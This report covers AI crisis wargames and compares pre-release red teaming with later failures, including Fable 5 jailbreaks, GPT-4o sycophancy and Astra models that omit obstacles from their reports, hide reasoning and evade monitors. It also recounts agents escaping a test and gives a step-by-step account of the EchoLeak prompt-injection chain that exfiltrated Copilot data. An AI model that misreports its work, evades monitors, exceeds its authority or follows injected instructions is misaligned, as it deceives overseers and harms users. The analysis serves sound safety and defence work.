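RAND has run a longer series of games about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Its report covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios were about energy, one in Europe and one in Korea, and the others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In each, AI advances faster than governments can manage it, and the players have to decide what to do immediately and in the longer term. The report collects what the players thought they would need if society, the economy and control over the technology started to break down.

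*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, which was run four times beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, the players took the roles of senior officials who advise the US president, and the facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They have not communicated, and nobody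 knows their goals.

In all four sessions, the players first wanted to find out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted the United States to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

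The players also wanted to switch off infected machines without shutting down everything else, but they doubted that the government could. It would need to know which machines were in use and reach their makers and operators, some of which are abroad. An off switch would also have to work after an attacker had taken over the software, so some players suggested building it into the hardware. A switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city would be an attractive target for attackers, and players in two sessions discussed the risks to security and civil rights.

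The players wanted to examine the rogue AI quickly, but most people with the expertise to do so work for private companies. They also thought the United States had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

Some of these findings follow from the script. Players who don't know who attacked them will ask for better ways to find out. The finding that the possible answers demand incompatible responses is more useful, because a government can plan for that conflict. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. An analyst who says that no plan exists may not know about it. The fourth session is stronger evidence on such points, since all 11 of its players had worked in government.

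### European cabinets and a national champion

Three exercises in Europe revealed similar gaps in a less extreme crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

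In the first turn, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government loses most of its influence because restricting FlowGPT no longer keeps the capability from criminals.

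The officials had no agreed threshold for calling a series of attacks a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing before they could respond. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They suggested using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information. Many outside red teamers also depend on developers for access, but a government can make access a condition of its funding and contracts before a crisis starts.

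Neither the American nor the European exercises estimate how likely such a crisis is. The organisers chose serious events that would give officials difficult decisions. Smith and colleagues set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026. That period has passed, but this does not count against the exercise, which was meant to prepare people rather than predict events.

Governments can check some of the gaps without a catastrophe scenario. Officials could ask the manufacturer of one type of delivery robot to stop every unit in one district on a quiet Sunday morning, and time how long it takes. They could also give their own experts 48 hours to find out what they can about a model without the developer's help.

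## What came to light after release

The failures of released systems help check the tests done before release. For each public flaw, one can look up what the testers did and sort the flaw into one of four groups: the developer found and fixed it, found it but released the system anyway, tested for that kind of flaw but missed it, or never tested for it. Flaws in the first group rarely make the news because there is little to report once they are fixed.

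### Weaknesses that OpenAI knew about

OpenAI found several weaknesses in GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model, before releasing it. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, and thezvi considers the problem partly solved. OpenAI released the model with two other weaknesses. The card discloses that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor its reasoning.

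When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it warned that the model was more likely to hide or disguise its reasoning, which makes its work harder to check afterwards, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). On September 28, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in its tests, according to *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese news report from Thanh Niên. OpenAI's warning about hidden reasoning does not show that it knew about the rule-breaking, which is a different fault.

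Thanh Niên reports that in September, between these two releases, OpenAI withheld Astra 6.1, although it was better than earlier models in some ways. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model was not good enough at staying within its permitted scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is a notable change from the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined in 2024, none of which had stopped a release, though Thanh Niên does not credit a red team with finding the problems. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also had a reporting problem. That problem may have been much milder, but outsiders would need to know OpenAI's threshold to judge why it released this model after withholding the other.

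In July, about 700 AI agents escaped from a test that was meant to be secure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that OpenAI used the breach to develop new tests of whether a model will exceed its authority. These tests may have contributed to the decision on Astra 6.1, which involved the same kind of fault.

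### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The tests of Claude Fable 5 are easier to compare with what followed, because Anthropic published them in detail and the first serious dispute came within three days. Anthropic's system card (2026) reports about 100,000 attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards in the bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak. Only two succeeded, each on a single task. But these participants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants also couldn't use highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards had blocked them.

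The UK institute had more success. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get an agent to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model on June 9.

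Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said before the launch that thousands of hours of red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the institute's result, because the institute's jailbreak did not count as universal. But a customer who read only Anthropic's statement would be unlikely to realize that testers had got forbidden answers in an afternoon.

Anthropic rejected an independent attacker's claim, made soon after the release, to have found a bypass. According to SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the examples and that the rest contained only public information. The attacker could have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's, since Anthropic's apps pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

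In a second report, researchers at Amazon described a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

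The Amazon case fits two groups. Anthropic had tested for jailbreaks but apparently missed this technique, since it had to train a new classifier to block it. The UK institute had already shown that people could get forbidden answers about finding vulnerabilities, so Anthropic knew about the general weakness at release.

Anthropic also disputes how serious the failure was. Its safeguards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety, and it says the Amazon technique got past them only for requests within this margin. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tried them, and all eight models it tested could write the same exploit.

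Anthropic's draft grading scheme would rate such cases from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

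By this rule, the Amazon technique would probably rate close to 0. The rule is a sensible way to measure danger but a poor way to measure whether a safeguard worked, because the safeguard was supposed to block these requests and did not. Anthropic also published the scale after the incident, so a rating from an outside body would be more convincing.

### A repair that testers checked

The same system card contains the best-documented success. An attacker can split a cyberattack into small steps that each look harmless. To measure this weakness, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that does not refuse harmful requests. It could continue for up to 400 turns and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short tasks against the ordinary safeguards of Opus 4.7, 57% against those of Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5.

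The attacking program was the same each time, so the fall from 57% to 5% is strong evidence that the new safeguards made this attack much harder. It is weaker evidence about other attackers, because Anthropic built the program as part of its work on improving the safeguards. A partner company, Trajectory Labs, provides a partial check. It had a jailbreak that worked on an early version of the safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the final version. It then used the adapted jailbreak to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, so the changes had slowed a skilled attacker but not stopped it.

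On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had been able to use the model for only three days by then, so this adds little to the evidence from tests before release.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft had defences against the kind of attack that became known as EchoLeak, and all of them failed together. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal confidential data from it by sending one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe four steps, each of which got past a different obstacle:

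- The email contained an indirect prompt injection, worded like an ordinary business request to a colleague. A classifier that looked for injections did not recognise it.
- When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot read the email and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed links to outside sites, but only when they were written in the usual format.
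- The address belonged to an image instead of a link. The employee's software loads images automatically, so nobody had to click.
- The software accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any other address, and so passed the data on to the attacker.

The hidden instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen nothing worse than a broken image.

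This flaw was in scope but missed. Microsoft had built a classifier for exactly this kind of attack, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, notes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen other products. The existence of the classifier doesn't show how thoroughly Microsoft tested the complete system. A team that tested each defence separately might have approved all of them, because the Teams service is harmless until someone gets Copilot to produce the right address. Aim Labs could work on one obstacle at a time and then combine the solutions.

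Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. That is reassuring, but victims are less likely to report an attack designed to leave no sign they can see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update within three days.

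OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the testing. Results from standard tests of abilities and behaviour were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, so an update like this one may have had none. Staff experts spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Others were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported flattery.

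Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users liked the new version. The company weighed this result against the experts' vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The comparison of the two versions could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the same ratings, and it now thinks this contributed to the flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial individually, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them.

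OpenAI's formal tests had never covered flattery, although its rules for the model discouraged it and its researchers had discussed the risk. The case therefore belongs in the last group, even though experts had felt uneasy about the update. How much weight OpenAI should have given their warning depends partly on how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in the previous year, but it did not report how often this had happened.

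The company has since added tests for flattery and now allows behaviour problems to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

### Why the cases do not add up to a share

Sorted into the four groups, the cases look like this:

| Group | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and fixed | Splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps (Fable 5, largely fixed) |
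| Found but released anyway | Hidden reasoning (GPT-6 Astra); obstacles left out of reports (GPT-6.2 Astra); answers to single forbidden questions (Fable 5) |
| In scope but missed | Amazon's technique (Fable 5); EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) |
| Never in scope | Flattery (GPT-4o) |

The developers knew about four of these seven flaws (57%) before release. If the last two Fable 5 entries are one flaw that Anthropic knew about, the share is four of six (67%). If they are one flaw that it missed, the share is three of six (50%). None of these figures estimates the share of all vulnerabilities that developers find before release.

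The share of flaws that a developer finds before release is hard to measure, partly because nobody knows the total. Suppose a developer finds 40 flaws before release and outsiders report 10 more in the following year. The developer seems to have found 80%, but if another 150 flaws are still undiscovered, the true share is 20%. The apparent share also falls when outsiders search harder, even though the original tests haven't changed. Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, but here there is almost no overlap because outsiders can't rediscover a flaw that the developer has already removed.

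Companies and researchers also choose which failures to publish. Millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery, and a security company had good reason to publicise EchoLeak. Other flaws are much less publicly documented. In June 2026 Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another flaw that could have let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed it, knew of no attacks and did not need customers to act. It published the notice only for transparency, and a company that did not disclose such fixes would look safer than Microsoft. The notice is too brief to show whether anyone had tested for the flaw before release.

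Changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, found that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222% in two years. But the number of its programmes that accept such reports also doubled over two years, so reports per programme rose only about 60%. That increase could come from more flaws, more people looking or better tools.

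The failures that testing prevents are even harder to count. Nobody will learn what Astra 6.1 would have done in public, and when a developer fixes a flaw, nobody can tell whether an attacker would have found it.

No published study seems to measure whether red-team findings reduced later failures. A company with many similar products could run one by choosing at random which products its red team tests before release, then counting the serious flaws that outsiders report in the first year. If untested products averaged four such reports and tested ones three, and the reports arrived independently, the company would need about 110 products, 55 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's red team has tested about that many products, but it did not choose them at random. Few companies would willingly leave a risky product untested, so a more realistic study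 might compare a short test with a long one.

### From a report to a repair

A finding prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Staff first triage each report, deciding whether the problem is real and new and how urgent it is. They then reproduce the problem, fix it and test the fix.

Anthropic reproduced the behaviour described in the Amazon report and tried the same tasks on other models, which helped it judge the severity. It then trained a classifier that recognises the technique and blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Access returned on July 1 after a 19-day suspension.

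A fix that blocks 99% of attempts still leaves an opening for someone who can try hundreds of times, so its testers have to look closely at the few answers that get through.

The new classifier introduced as a repair also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had earlier accepted the same tradeoff in biology, where Fable 5 often handed questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these handovers by about 85%. Most of the earlier handovers therefore involved questions that the company was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. A developer can close a reported flaw quickly by blocking everything near it, but finding out which blocks are necessary takes much longer.

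OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after it was reported. Its changes included removing unusual links and embedded images from outside emails before Copilot reads them.

### The flood of reports

Triage has become much harder since AI tools made vulnerability reports easy to write. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, its highest total ever. Other platforms have seen similar growth. Ng reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that submissions to Immunefi, which specialises in cryptocurrency, rose 136% in the first nine months of the year.

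Many of the new reports are useful. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says submissions have grown 2.8-fold since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9-fold. The share of valid reports has fallen by about a third, though the final share may be higher because some recent reports still await a decision. Sprague says she cannot tell how much of the increase comes from AI, because many reports combine a person's work with a model's.

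Individual projects can fare much worse. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that the project received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. Over 15% used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5%, so the project had far more to read and found fewer real vulnerabilities. Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026.

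Lee dates the change to February 2026, when more capable models appeared, and describes submissions before then as "human-only". Stenberg's experience suggests the trouble began earlier for some projects. The maintainers of Node.js, software that runs much of the web, had already received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than they could handle, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

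HackerOne now also uses AI agents to sort reports. The agents process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases such as spam and duplicates. If the researcher objects, a person reviews the decision. Lee reports that the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

The software company Elastic built its own agent to review vulnerability reports. It costs roughly $2 per report and agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 past cases. Agreement is an incomplete measure when most reports are invalid. At curl's recent rate of valid reports, a program that rejected everything would be right more than 95% of the time but miss every real vulnerability. A company that relies on such an agent should also publish how many valid reports the agent wrongly dismisses.

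When triage gets faster, reports pile up with the engineers who have to fix the flaws. HackerOne reports that the average time to fix a vulnerability fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, but the number of valid reports still waiting grew by 131%. The average presumably includes only vulnerabilities that have been fixed, so a team that fixes easy flaws quickly and leaves the hard ones will have a lower average and a longer queue. HackerOne sells services to deal with this backlog, so it has an interest in drawing attention to it, but a developer whose automated attacker produced thousands of working attacks overnight would face the same problem.

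### How far the comparison goes

Bug bounties and AI red teaming now overlap. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, and EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with ordinary weaknesses in how software loads images. Both depend on outsiders who expect payment and on staff who can tell real findings from convincing but false ones.

Bug bounties for AI differ from those for ordinary software most in how clearly they define a flaw. Software either lets a stranger read a private file or it does not, and two reports of the same mistake in the code are duplicates. Two jailbreaks with different wording may or may not be the same flaw, and companies disagree about what counts at all. The fastest-growing kind of AI vulnerability in HackerOne's summary of its data is the leaking of a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. Reports of it rose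 557% in two years. Anthropic publishes such instructions itself and does not treat revealing them as a security problem, so a finding that another company pays for would earn nothing there.

The measures against low-quality reports could also reduce the variety of participants. HackerOne requires bounty reporters to verify their identity. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, makes researchers give up one SOL for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if the report is a duplicate. Node.js first required a minimum reputation score, then stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers without a score, who must now contact its security team another way. These rules keep out people who submit whatever a model has written, but they would also discourage someone like the Singapore participant who discovered that a simple question in Khmer revealed a secret, if that person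 had never reported a flaw before.
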